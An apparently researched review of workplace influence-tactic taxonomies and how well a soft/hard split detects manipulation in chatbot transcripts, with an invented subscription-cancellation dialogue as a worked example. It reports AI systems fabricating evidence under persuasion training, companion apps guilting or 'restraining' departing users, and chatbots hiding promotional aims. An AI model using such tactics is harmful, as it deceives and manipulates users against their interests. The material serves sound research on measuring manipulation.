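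The differences between more and less reactant people were similar for all seven strategies, although reactance theory predicts the biggest differences for threats and pressure, which most clearly restrict freedom. Ratings of choice didn't differ at all. Reactant people may be more suspicious of influence in general. The effects accounted for about 1% of the variation or less. The analysis also treated roughly 1,400 ratings from 37 people as separate observations, which makes such small differences look more certain than they are.

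### Does a boss's tactic feel like a trick?

An older survey, Michela's *Understanding employees' reactions to supervisors' influence behaviors* (2007), used Yukl's categories and a more ordinary setting. Michela asked 316 people in a Canadian community to imagine a boss using each of nine tactics. Each person rated all nine on one of five qualities, such as how much they would feel "deceived or tricked". The table gives the average scores out of 9 for three of these qualities.

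| Tactic | Deceived or tricked | Directness | Respected as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 1.60 | 6.16 | 7.12 |
| Rational persuasion | 1.91 | 7.26 | 6.59 |
| Inspirational appeals | 2.35 | 6.19 | 6.78 |
| Exchange | 4.50 | 5.08 | 4.33 |
| Legitimating | 4.55 | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| Ingratiation | 4.61 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| Personal appeals | 4.96 | 3.51 | 3.76 |
| Coalition | 5.59 | 3.73 | 2.63 |
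| Pressure | 6.65 | 5.67 | 1.58 |

The largest gap in the deception scores is between inspirational appeals and exchange, so it doesn't match the split between soft and hard tactics. The three tactics below the gap correlated most closely as a group in Mullaney's pooled data. Ingratiation, a soft tactic, felt about as deceptive as legitimating, a hard one, and considerably less direct.

Pressure got the highest score for deception even though people considered it fairly direct. An open demand seems unlikely to trick anyone, so respondents may have used the question to express general disapproval. The other ratings support this explanation. Tactics that scored lower on respect scored higher on deception, with a correlation of −0.99 across the nine tactics, even though different people rated deception and respect.

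The descriptions probably affected the answers too. They included the ingratiating supervisor's motive, which is to put you in a good mood before asking for something. People usually aren't told this when someone flatters them at work. The descriptions also defined rational persuasion as using "logic and facts", so respondents weren't rating arguments that contained false figures.

Michela then studied 180 employees of an energy company who had reported how often their supervisors used each tactic. For each employee, he multiplied each tactic's frequency by its deception score from the community survey and added up the results. Employees with higher totals felt much less committed to their supervisors (a correlation of −0.77) and somewhat more distressed (0.29).

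How strangers judge a tactic can therefore help predict how employees feel about a boss who uses it. But totals based on respect predicted both outcomes just as well, so the data can't separate the effect of deception from that of disrespect. The same people also rated the tactics and the outcomes, as in many of the earlier studies.

### Why the same tactic gets different verdicts

How hard a tactic looks can depend on the other tactics listed with it. In *Ethical preferences for influencing superiors*, Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2009) asked 9,990 managers and professionals in 41 societies how ethical they considered different ways of influencing a boss. The questionnaire included extreme behaviour such as bribery and blackmail, and earlier work on it had shown that Kipnis's hard tactics, such as coalitions, were relatively neutral by comparison. Respondents across the societies broadly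 agreed on which types of behaviour were more ethical. However, they were judging what subordinates may do to a boss, so their answers don't show how it feels to be the target.

An employee's relationship with their supervisor also matters. Sheer (2012), in *Supervisors' Use of Influence Tactics for Extra-Role Tasks*, surveyed 208 employees in Hong Kong and compared those who belonged to their supervisor's inner circle with those who didn't. Membership mainly affected how they perceived soft and neutral tactics, and made little difference to how they saw hard ones. For example, an employee might welcome a compliment from a boss they are close to and distrust the same words from another, but dislike a threat from either.

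People also consider why someone is using a tactic on them. *Influence strategies and work outcomes* linked an assertive approach to better performance and commitment when subordinates thought it had to do with their own ability, and to worse results on most measures when they attributed it to a poor relationship with the boss.

Combining tactics can also change how people judge them. *Test of a Justice-Based Model of Subordinates' Resistance to Downward Influence Attempts* reports that subordinates resisted hard tactics less when managers also used soft ones. The explanation that best fit the data was that the combination made subordinates feel fairly treated. A coder who labels each sentence separately would miss this effect.

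The sex of the people involved can affect how a tactic is judged. In *Gender differences in the perception of organizational influence tactics* (1991), 152 managers and professionals judged a short account of office politics. They viewed a manipulator of their own sex more favourably, and were more tolerant when the victim was of the opposite sex. The account described the same behaviour each time, so some of the disagreement between raters comes from whom they identify with.

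Targets who suspect insincerity seem to hold it against the source. Valle, Kacmar and Andrews (2015) studied 203 subordinates of 59 managers at a state agency. Managers generally gave better ratings to subordinates they liked, but this tendency was weaker when they thought the subordinates' influence attempts were insincere.

Suspicion depends on noticing the tactic. *Ingratiation in the Workplace*, a survey of 228 supervisor-subordinate pairs in Chinese firms, found that supervisors were less likely to notice ingratiation by politically skilled subordinates. Supervisors who were politically skilled themselves were more likely to notice it.

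## How do studies of language models use or replace these lists?

Among studies of language models, the coding study by Deaconu and colleagues uses Yukl's list most directly. In that study, a person tries to influence a model. Researchers who study what chatbots write to people mostly use newer lists, which differ in what they count as acceptable influence.

### Prompts written from a questionnaire

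Each prompt had to cover all four IBQ-G items for its tactic. For example, one item about inspirational appeals describes presenting a task as exciting and worthwhile, so the prompt tells the model it has an opportunity to do something exciting and worthwhile. The ingratiation prompt tells the model nobody is better qualified for the problem. The exchange prompt promises to credit the model and to make its answer the reference solution.

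Deaconu and colleagues kept seven of the eleven tactics and dropped four:

- Apprising describes a personal benefit to the target, and they found it hard to write a plausible one for a model.
- Collaboration offers help, which might have made the model wait for the user instead of finishing the task.
- Consultation asks for suggestions, so the model might have returned partial advice instead of a full solution.
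- Coalition overlapped with legitimating, since both rely on outside support, and it would have brought extra people into a simple request.

The problems with collaboration and consultation come from the test, which required the model to solve the whole task in one reply. The problem with apprising comes from using a model as the target, and it disappears when the target is a person, who can easily gain or lose from a decision.

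The team wrote two prompts for pressure because they saw two ways to read the questionnaire. Both prompts say the task is compulsory and warn of "very negative consequences" if the work is poor. The user will watch the model as it works in one prompt and review the work afterwards in the other. A plain request served as the control.

The team tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on two benchmarks. LiveCodeBench has 1,055 self-contained programming problems, and the team also used 485 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve repairing real software. Four models answered every prompt three times and the fifth answered once, producing about 180,000 responses. The statistical tests used only the first answer to each prompt, fewer than 70,000 responses in total.

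The effect sizes in this table are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 usually counts as small.

| Measure | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Less with both pressure prompts (d up to 0.25) | No significant effect of tactic |
| Security warnings | More with both pressure prompts (d up to 0.30) | No significant effect of tactic |
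| Comments in the code | Fewer with pressure and exchange, more with legitimating (d up to 0.28) | No significant effect of tactic |
| Length of the code | No significant effect of tactic | Longer with pressure (d = 0.21) |

In one LiveCodeBench problem, Llama 3.1 had to write code to split a string into dictionary words with as few characters left over as possible. It wrote a correct, well-commented solution after the plain request, but a terser one with faulty logic after the pressure prompt.

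Such failures were only slightly more common under pressure. On LiveCodeBench, the choice of tactic accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in correctness and 2% of the variation in security warnings. The choice of model usually mattered far more, accounting for 11% of the variation in correctness on SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers attribute the pressure results partly to urgency, but neither prompt sets a deadline. Each combines an order, monitoring and a threat, so the experiment can't show which of these made the results worse. The results also didn't follow the split between soft and hard tactics. Legitimating, like pressure, counts as hard, yet it had no significant effect on correctness or security and was associated with more comments.

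Deaconu and colleagues suggest that coercive language in the training data may tend to appear alongside short, hurried answers, and that the model reproduces this pattern. They don't claim that the model feels threatened. Pressure works badly on both people and models, but their explanation for models doesn't require reactance, the usual explanation for people's resistance.

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) covers phrases that people add to instructions for a model. It combines categories from several earlier lists, including the 42 techniques that Muir and colleagues compiled. One of its categories, "contextual legitimization", includes logical reasons, evidence and false information. The name resembles Yukl's "legitimating" tactic, but Yukl would call most of this rational persuasion. Like the workplace lists, the paper gives honest and invented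 reasons the same label.

### A source with no rank, colleagues or budget

A brief search found no study that labels chatbots' messages to people with Kipnis's or Yukl's categories. Judging how well the categories fit therefore still means trying them on examples.

Some tactics need only words. A chatbot can give reasons, offer praise, appeal to someone's ideals, point out a personal benefit or repeat a reminder much as Priya can. The others depend on something the source has, such as authority, allies or a reward to offer. A chatbot has to get these from its operator or make them up.

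| Tactic | What a chatbot might write | What the message relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimating | "Under the returns policy, you have to send it back within 30 days." | The shop's rules |
| Coalition | "Most walkers who bought this jacket gave it five stars." | Customers the user can't question |
| Exchange | "If you join the mailing list, I'll take 10% off." | The shop's money |
| Sanctions | "If you don't confirm your identity, I'll lock the account." | The bank's control of the account |
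| Personal appeals | "After all our talks, would you stay a little longer for me?" | The user's sense of friendship |

Legitimating transfers most easily, because a shop's rules apply whether a person or a chatbot cites them. But chatbots also cite their own rules to resist a user's request, such as by saying they aren't allowed to write a fake review. A codebook needs to exclude these refusals, or a cautious model will look as if it uses a lot of hard influence.

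The coalition tactic changes more when a chatbot uses it. When Priya tells Tom that Sam and Leila agree with her, he knows them both and can ask them whether they do. The satisfied walkers the chatbot mentions are anonymous, and they haven't agreed to support anything. Recent schemes for coding AI influence call this social proof, and a codebook would do better to use that name than to broaden the definition of coalition.

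A chatbot has little of its own to trade. It can offer to do more work, but most users expect that anyway. But it can offer discounts supplied by its operator and ask for something other than money in return, such as an email address or more of the user's time.

A chatbot's ability to impose sanctions depends on what its operator has connected it to. A bank's assistant, for example, may be able to lock an account. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports coercive language in apps that offer friendship or romance. In one reply, the companion acts out grabbing the departing user by the arm and says, "No, you're not going." The wording is very hard, but the user can still close the app. A coder has to decide whether hardness refers to the options the message describes or to the options the user actually has.

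Consultation and collaboration, on Yukl's list, are tactics people use to support a request they have made. Chatbots seem to use both constantly. An assistant that drafts a letter, for example, may ask what to change and offer to shorten it, but the user made the request and the assistant is only carrying it out. The labels therefore make sense only for passages in which the assistant promotes something, such as a purchase or a longer conversation.

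### Three places to draw the line

Instead of adapting workplace lists, several AI researchers have started from a list of persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. That list also came from research on people influencing models, in this case on how to talk a model out of its safety rules. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, expanded it to 42 strategies and sorted them into three groups:

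- 31 aligned strategies, which they treat as acceptable
- 4 distortive ones: false information, misrepresenting real evidence, false promises and rumours
- 7 coercive ones: threats, social punishment, creating dependency, discouragement, dictating what the target should believe, impersonating an authority, and misstating the rules for the decision

The distortive group covers lies, which the workplace lists have no category for. But the aligned group is broad enough to include appeals to guilt and fear, artificial shortages, and priming, which the researchers define as a subtle and often unconscious way of activating thoughts. If manipulation means hidden influence, priming is one of the clearest examples of it.

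In PUPPET, Shen and colleagues examine three features of influence: whether the source hides its real aim, exploits a weakness, and tailors the message to the user. Influence can count as manipulation without having all three. Their 17 tactics are ways of exploiting a weakness, so flattery is a possible means of manipulation but doesn't establish it on its own. To judge whether manipulation is also wrong, they consider, among other things, how vulnerable the user is and whether the user can reverse the result.

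De Freitas and colleagues define emotional manipulation by a companion app as a message, sent after the user says goodbye, that invokes an emotion and is meant to override the decision to leave. Because the definition depends on timing, "What are you doing tonight?" is small talk in the middle of a chat but could count as pressure to respond after a farewell.

This table shows where each scheme puts four common kinds of influence. For comparison, the second column gives their place on the workplace lists.

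| | Workplace lists | Wei and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | De Freitas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Ingratiation (soft) | Aligned | Emotional lever | No category |
| Appeals to authority | Often legitimating or coalition (hard) | Aligned if citing an expert or trusted source, coercive if posing as an official | Social norm lever | No category |
| Guilt | No category | Aligned, as a negative emotion appeal | Emotional lever | Closest to "premature exit" and "emotional neglect" |
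| Time pressure | Part of Kipnis's assertiveness (hard) | Aligned | Attention lever, under scarcity | No category |

Wei and colleagues treat all four as acceptable in their ordinary forms, while Shen and colleagues list them as possible means of manipulation. Much of the disagreement comes from the different situations they studied. In Wei's study, one model plays a prosecutor openly seeking a conviction from a juror played by another model, so only the method can be objectionable. In Shen's study, an assistant gives everyday advice while pursuing an aim the user doesn't know about, which makes even mild methods suspect.

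A shop's chatbot could resemble either case, depending on whether users know it is there to sell. A team that borrows either list therefore also assumes something about how much users know.

None of the three schemes divides tactics into soft and hard. Wei and colleagues come closest, because most of their coercive strategies would count as hard. But they treat even gently told lies as equally misaligned, and they accept time pressure, which Kipnis would have grouped with orders and demands.

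### Training a model to win

Wei and colleagues also tested what happens when training mainly rewards persuasion. They based their game on criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor and argued for conviction over three rounds using a fixed set of evidence. A larger model played the juror and gave a probability of guilt after each round. Training rewarded the prosecutor mainly for raising that probability. Because each case came with its full evidence, the team could check whether the prosecutor had invented any.

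The smaller prosecutor raised a sceptical juror's probability of guilt, which began at 10%, by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. Its inventions rose from about one per game to more than six. It also told the juror what to believe much more often.

The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, and either could win. Logical appeals were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation and false information.

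Next, the researchers gave the prosecutor a list of permitted and forbidden strategies and subtracted points for each forbidden strategy it used. After 200 training steps, the number of distinct forbidden strategies per game had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, and distortive ones were more difficult to remove. A developer who judged progress only by how hard the tactics were would have seen a big improvement while much of the dishonesty remained.

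The models may not have been lying in the ordinary sense. When asked about their invented claims, the trained prosecutors often accepted them as facts of the case, and they became worse at spotting inventions as training went on. Extra training made them almost perfect at spotting inventions but barely changed how many forbidden strategies they used. A codebook that recorded deception only when a model knew its claim was false would miss many of these inventions.

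The game had no human participants, and the model that played the juror also labelled the strategies. Real jurors might have been harder to fool, or might have resented being told what to believe.

### Tactics and their effects on people

A tactic label doesn't show how much a message changes someone's mind. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday topics, such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden harmful or beneficial aim. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high for people whose model had a harmful aim.

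The team applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to all the conversations, which produced nine scores. Eight had almost no correlation with how far people's ratings moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. The comparison measured only the size of the movement, so moving away from the advice counted the same as moving toward it. Even so, counting manipulative messages is a poor substitute for asking users what they now believe.

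The farewell study measured behaviour instead. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion app and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps and found six tactics. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, the sixth app, focuses on wellbeing and used none.

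The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, appeared in 34% of the manipulative replies. Physical or coercive restraint appeared in 13% of the manipulative replies, or about one in twenty of all replies from those five apps.

In a later experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones. They sent an average of 0.23 more messages after the ordinary farewell and 1.59 more after the companion "grabbed" them by the arm. They sent the most, 3.60, after a much gentler reply: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

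The gentle reply also met the least resistance. Among people who kept writing, the researchers found negative reactions in 4% of the conversations that followed it and 33% of those that followed the restraint. The gentle reply works by withholding something, a tactic that isn't on Yukl's list, but a coder who had to choose between soft and hard would probably call it soft.

Labels may still help users if they come with an explanation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that labelled the model's tactics and explained its aim. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim than those of people who saw no such explanation. Because the interface combined the two, the experiment can't show whether the labels would have worked alone. It also can't show how often they would make people distrust an honest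 model, since every participant faced a manipulative one.

### Twenty-six turns out of 10,600

Threats and pressure can be extremely rare. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) analysed 1,017 conversations from a 2019 dataset, in each of which a human crowd worker tried to persuade another person to give part of their earnings from the task to Save the Children. Language models only labelled the persuaders' 10,600 turns, giving each one of 41 strategies or a label such as "greeting".

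The main labelling model labelled seven turns as containing threats or other pressure, 17 as urgency and two as scarcity. Together these 26 turns make up 0.2% of all turns. A rule that flagged only these tactics would have left at least 97% of the conversations unflagged, whatever the persuaders said about the charity.

The number of turns coded as hard depends on how the researchers classified guilt and social proof. They placed guilt, which accounted for 129 turns, under norms and morality because it works through a sense of obligation. Counting it as hard would raise the hard total from 26 turns to 155, or 1.5%. If social proof also counted as hard, on the grounds that it resembles coalition, the total would be 346 turns, or 3.3%, about 13 times the original count.

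Guilt is also the only strategy that the study linked to significantly fewer donations, and it is among those that a rule for threats, pressure and urgency would have missed. People donated in 33% of the conversations that included guilt and 56% of the others. Persuaders may have turned to guilt after sensing reluctance, which would fit the finding that the donation rate was lowest when guilt first appeared late in the conversation.

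False alarms are also a serious problem when tactics are rare. If a labelling model caught all 26 hard turns but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would produce about 106 false alarms, and four out of five flags would be wrong. A team would need people to check the flagged turns before drawing conclusions.

The 0.2% figure probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that sells things. Crowd workers who ask strangers for a donation have no power over them and no limited offer to advertise. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) counts tactics by sentence in three persuasion scenarios. Scarcity accounted for almost none of the sentences about a donation, 6.4% of those in a scenario called MakeMePay, and 15% of those about a hotel. A team should therefore measure how common each tactic is in its own setting before deciding how many examples its coders need.

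Reasoning seems to be the main tactic language models use even when no one has told them to persuade, as it is for people at work. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with language models, found that logical appeal was the most common technique. The mix of techniques depended much more on the topic and the model than on how the user wrote, although compliments were more common when users shared personal anecdotes. A sample from a single model or topic could therefore misrepresent chatbots in general.

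A rule that flags only hard tactics would work best against a chatbot that threatens customers or keeps pestering them. It would probably have missed the chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' study, which used superlatives and emotional language to promote sponsored books.

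## Can coders apply the split to a chatbot transcript?

Coders can label most messages in a transcript as soft or hard, but they can't identify the manipulative ones from those labels alone. An invented conversation shows why. Helen pays £12 a month for a language-learning app and asks its chatbot to cancel her subscription. The setting is realistic, since 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes research by the Center for Democracy & Technology on how chatbots exploit people's emotions to keep them paying.

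The chatbot sends Helen eight messages. She repeats her request after each of the first seven, and the chatbot opens the cancellation form before sending the eighth.

| | The chatbot's message | Tactic | Soft or hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You're one of our most committed learners. Are you sure you want to stop now?" | Ingratiation | Soft |
| 2 | "Under your plan's terms, you'll pay for another month unless you cancel by midnight." | Legitimating | Hard |
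| 3 | "Our research shows that people forget 80% of their vocabulary within a month of stopping." | Rational persuasion | Soft |
| 4 | "If you stay, I'll halve the price for three months. It then goes back to £12, and you can leave whenever you like." | Exchange | Soft |
| 5 | "Company policy is that you have to speak to an adviser first, and they're away until Monday." | Legitimating | Hard |
| 6 | "Why don't we pause your plan instead? Would one month or two suit you better?" | Consultation | Soft |
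| 7 | "If you cancel, I'll delete all your progress tonight." | Pressure | Hard |
| 8 | "You still haven't pressed Confirm. I'll keep reminding you until midnight so that we don't charge you again." | Pressure | Hard |

Some coders would call message 3 apprising because it describes a personal loss, but apprising is also a soft tactic. Only message 4 could move from soft to hard, because it uses exchange, which some schemes class as hard.

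To judge the messages, a coder also needs the company's records. Suppose they contain these facts:

- Helen has opened the app twice in three months.
- The company has done no research on forgetting, so the chatbot made up the 80%.
- Customers can cancel without speaking to anyone.
- Paused plans restart automatically, and so do the payments.
- The company keeps people's progress for two years after they leave.

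The next table gives answers to four more questions about each message. "Easily refuse" means refusing the message's request, judged by what Helen knows. The last column gives the result of a simple rule that hard messages are manipulative and soft ones aren't.

| | Is the claim true? | Is the aim disclosed? | Whose interest does it serve? | Can Helen easily refuse? | Manipulative? | Result of the rule |
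|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | The company's | Yes | Yes | Missed |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Helen's | No | No | Wrongly flagged |
| 3 | No | No | The company's | Yes | Yes | Missed |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes | No | Rightly passed |
| 5 | No | No | The company's | No | Yes | Caught |
| 6 | Nothing false, but incomplete | No | Mainly the company's | Yes | Yes | Missed |
| 7 | No | Yes | The company's | No | Yes | Caught |
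| 8 | Yes | Yes | Helen's | No | No | Wrongly flagged |

Here a message counts as manipulative if it gives Helen a false belief that matters to her decision, which is one version of the trickery account. Message 6 qualifies because she would naturally assume a paused plan stays paused until she restarts it.

### Counting the errors

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, so flagged | 2 (messages 5 and 7) | 2 (messages 2 and 8) |
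| Soft, so not flagged | 3 (messages 1, 3 and 6) | 1 (message 4) |

The rule flags two of the five manipulative messages, a recall of 40%. It also flags two messages that are not manipulative, so its precision is 50%. If exchange counted as hard, the rule would flag the honest discount too, and three of its five flags would be wrong.

These figures are only illustrative. The conversation deliberately includes every kind of result, but a real service might send only threats or only flattery.

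The figures also depend on what counts as manipulation. On the pressure account, only messages 5 and 7 would be manipulative, because they make leaving seem to have bad consequences. The rule would then flag every manipulative message, but half of its flags would still be wrong.

The soft and hard labels exactly match the column on refusing, so they measure what they should. In this example, the answers about truth identify manipulation better than the labels do, partly because the example defines manipulation by false beliefs.

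### Two coders, two kappas

Suppose one coder has the company's records and another has only the transcript. The first marks messages 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7 as manipulative. The second suspects the flattery, the adviser policy, the threat and the nagging, so marks 1, 5, 7 and 8. They agree on five of the eight messages (62.5%).

Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement expected by chance. The first coder marks 5/8 of the messages and the second marks 4/8. If they had placed their marks at random, they would both have said "manipulative" for 5/8 × 4/8 of the messages and both have said "not manipulative" for 3/8 × 4/8. These add up to 0.50, so:

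κ = (0.625 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.25

Now suppose they label the messages soft or hard and differ only on message 4, which the second coder calls hard. They agree on 7/8, and chance agreement is again 0.50:

κ = (0.875 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.75

*What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) cites a common rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.60 is substantial agreement and one above 0.80 is almost perfect. The kappa for the soft and hard labels is well above 0.60, yet the rule based on them still misses three of the five manipulative messages. High agreement shows that coders understand a category in the same way, but not that the category is useful for identifying manipulation.

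Eight messages are far too few for a real test. If the second coder had not labeled message 8 as manipulation, kappa for the manipulation labels would have risen from 0.25 to 0.53.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every case gets the same label. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion and sycophancy in voice conversations, a human coder and a language model checked 19 cases for the use of questions. The human found questions in all 19 and the model in 17, so they agreed on 89.5%. When one coder always says yes, the agreement expected by chance equals the other coder's share of yeses, which here was also 17/19, so kappa was 0.

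Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. If two coders each mark 10 of 100 replies and agree on 90, their kappa is only 0.44. Under AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, which gives (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.88. Because the two measures can differ this much on the same data, a team should choose its measure before seeing the results and publish the raw counts.

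### How well people agree on real dialogue

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) is the closest real dataset to Helen's conversation. The researchers had language models write conversations in which a chatbot steers a simulated user towards something, such as a paid upgrade. In most prompts they asked for one of seven manipulative tactics, and in the rest they asked the chatbot only to be persuasive or helpful. Seven people rated 553 of these conversations. To measure agreement, the researchers had three people rate each conversation in a subset of 100.

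Other teams have used dialogue between people. *MentalManip* (2024) covers film scripts. *CLAIM* (2025) covers courtroom exchanges, and its coders reached an alpha of 0.41 when identifying the tactics in the manipulative exchanges. The table separates agreement on whether something is manipulative from agreement on the tactic. In the table, α is Krippendorff's alpha and κ is kappa.

| Dataset | Material | Is it manipulative? | Which tactic? |
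|---|---|---|---|
| Contro and colleagues | Simulated chatbot conversations | α = 0.61 | α = 0.17 to 0.59 |
| Shen and colleagues | People's conversations with GPT-4o | α = 0.61 | α = 0.47 |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Chatbot replies | Not reported | κ = 0.35 to 0.49 |
| *Spontaneous Persuasion* | Chatbot replies | Not asked | κ = 0.60 or 0.85 |
| *MentalManip* | Film dialogue | κ = 0.60 | Not reported |

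In the first two datasets, people agreed more about whether a conversation was manipulative than about which tactic it contained. That seems to count against a codebook that starts with tactics.

*ChatbotManip* takes its tactics from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation. Unlike Yukl's, they aren't neutral descriptions, and they overlap. "Guilt-tripping" makes the target feel guilty for refusing, while "emotional blackmail" threatens sulking or the loss of a friendship. Two coders could easily agree that a reply was manipulative but choose different names for the tactic. Agreement ranged from 0.17 for "negging", in which the chatbot makes users feel bad about themselves and implies that refusing would confirm it, to 0.59 for peer pressure.

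The overall question was also easier than it would be in ordinary transcripts, because many cases were clear. Raters found manipulation in 84% of the conversations with a manipulative prompt and 10% of those with a helpful one. A real retention chatbot's conversations would probably be more like those with a prompt only to persuade, 75% of which raters called manipulative.

Agreement on more neutral categories can be better. For *Spontaneous Persuasion*, two experts labelled persuasion techniques in 53 AI replies and discussed their disagreements. Kappa was 0.60 when every technique had equal weight and 0.85 when the researchers pooled all the decisions, which gives common techniques more weight. The gap suggests the experts had more trouble with rare techniques. The discussion may have raised both figures.

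Five students labelled conversations between several people for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), and their agreement had a kappa of 0.43. They found anger and shaming fairly straightforward to recognise, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. A coder can't recognise feigned innocence without knowing whether the speaker is innocent.

None of these datasets uses Yukl's categories, but the results suggest that a team should expect moderate agreement among its coders at first and merge tactics they keep confusing.

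### Language models as coders

Language models can label far more transcripts than people can. On the general question in *ChatbotManip* of whether a conversation was manipulative, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 96% and a precision of 87%. The study's figures imply that about 67% to 76% of the conversations were manipulative, which makes these scores less impressive. A program that flagged every conversation would have had perfect recall and a precision in that range.

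Gemini did much worse on individual tactics, with precision between 44% and 69%. It found 91% of the conversations in which the chatbot played on fear, but more than half of its flags for that tactic were wrong. Newer models may do better, but no model can match everyone's labels when people disagree about which are right.

The labels also depend on which model assigns them. When Petrova and colleagues had three models label the same charity conversations, one labeled guilt in 104 conversations and the others in 35 and 36. All three agreed on only 16. Pairs of models agreed more on whether a turn contained persuasion at all (kappas of 0.66 to 0.75) than on the 41 detailed strategies (0.38 to 0.54).

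The choice of model used to label a transcript can affect the labels more than how much of the conversation it is given. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, found that changing the model altered the labels three to five times as much as extending the context from 4 turns to 16. Gemini missed many replies in which the chatbot agreed with a user's beliefs, often labelling them as validation. It found 31% of the cases that one human coder had marked and 46% of those that another had, so a team that relied on it would undercount this behaviour, which is close to flattery.

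*AICompanionBench* (2026) reported better agreement, with a kappa of 0.59 between models and a human coder on unsafe conversations with AI companions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* found almost no agreement between its classifier and two human coders, with kappas of 0.01 to 0.11. The researchers dropped the classifier and had the manipulative chatbot record its intended tactic before each reply. A team can get labels this way only if it controls the chatbot.

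Checking a model's labels is easier than coding from scratch, but it may make the model seem more accurate. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes a study in which people saw each quotation with the model's label and judged whether the label was correct. They rejected about a third of the labels for manipulation, social engineering and commitment, and about a fifth of those for the other five techniques. In one type of disputed case, the model had labelled a quotation as manipulation when an AI system had merely presented a finding in a new light. Reviewers who see only the model's labels also cannot add any that it missed.

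### Several tactics, several turns

Real messages are often less tidy than Helen's. The chatbot could have written, "You've worked so hard, and if you cancel I'll delete it all tonight," which combines ingratiation and pressure. A coder limited to one label has to drop one of the tactics, and that choice decides whether the message counts as soft or hard. It is better to label each tactic separately and mark the words that belong to it.

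But allowing several labels can lead to overcounting. *CogManip* tells its model judge to find as many strategies as possible in each turn and be reluctant to give a score of zero. Even one extra sympathetic sentence can count if the chatbot's recorded reasoning shows a plan behind it. These instructions may suit a search for hidden risks, but they would inflate an estimate of how often chatbots manipulate people.

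Other tactics show up only over several messages. No single message contains a refusal to cancel Helen's plan, but she has to ask eight times. A coder who judges each message separately would miss this obstruction, so the codebook needs some labels for whole conversations. *CogManip* offers a model. One form of "obfuscation" in its rules is avoiding a clear answer for at least two turns in a row, and "doubling down" applies only after the user has pointed out an error.

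The same problem arises when an AI agent helps one person deceive another. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to store details about a person's weaknesses, draft friendly follow-ups and schedule contact. Each request could look like ordinary relationship advice, but together they could set up a romance scam.

### Facts outside the transcript

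Without the company's records, a coder could not know that the chatbot made up the adviser policy in message 5. The codebook therefore needs a "can't tell" option for questions about truth and disclosure. Otherwise coders will guess, probably judging blunt messages to be dishonest and friendly ones honest.

Good evidence may help coders agree. For *What People Choose Not to Say*, two graduate students labelled 100 conversation samples for manipulation of information, using a full packet of evidence for each. Their kappa was 0.78, and a person's labels agreed with those of an evidence-checking AI system at 0.82. The categories differ from those in the other datasets, so the evidence may not be the only reason for the high agreement.

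The book experiments by Salvi and colleagues show that a transcript alone can be misleading. In one condition, they told the chatbot to hide that it was trying to persuade people, and it used fewer visible tactics. For example, the gap in personalised appeals between sponsored and other books fell from 65 to 33 percentage points. A coder who counted tactics would have rated this chatbot as less manipulative, although it was more secretive and harder for participants to detect. It still led 40.7% of participants to choose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance.

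A chatbot's omissions can matter as much as what it writes. In the same experiments, the tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding warnings about the other books and describing those books flatly. A coder who read only the description of the sponsored book would miss both. In Helen's case, a coder would need to compare the chatbot's descriptions of pausing and cancelling.

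Coders should also distinguish a chatbot disclosing its aim from the user understanding it. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants about promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning. Coders can record the disclosure, but they need evidence from the user to tell whether it had any effect.

### Yes or no, or how much?

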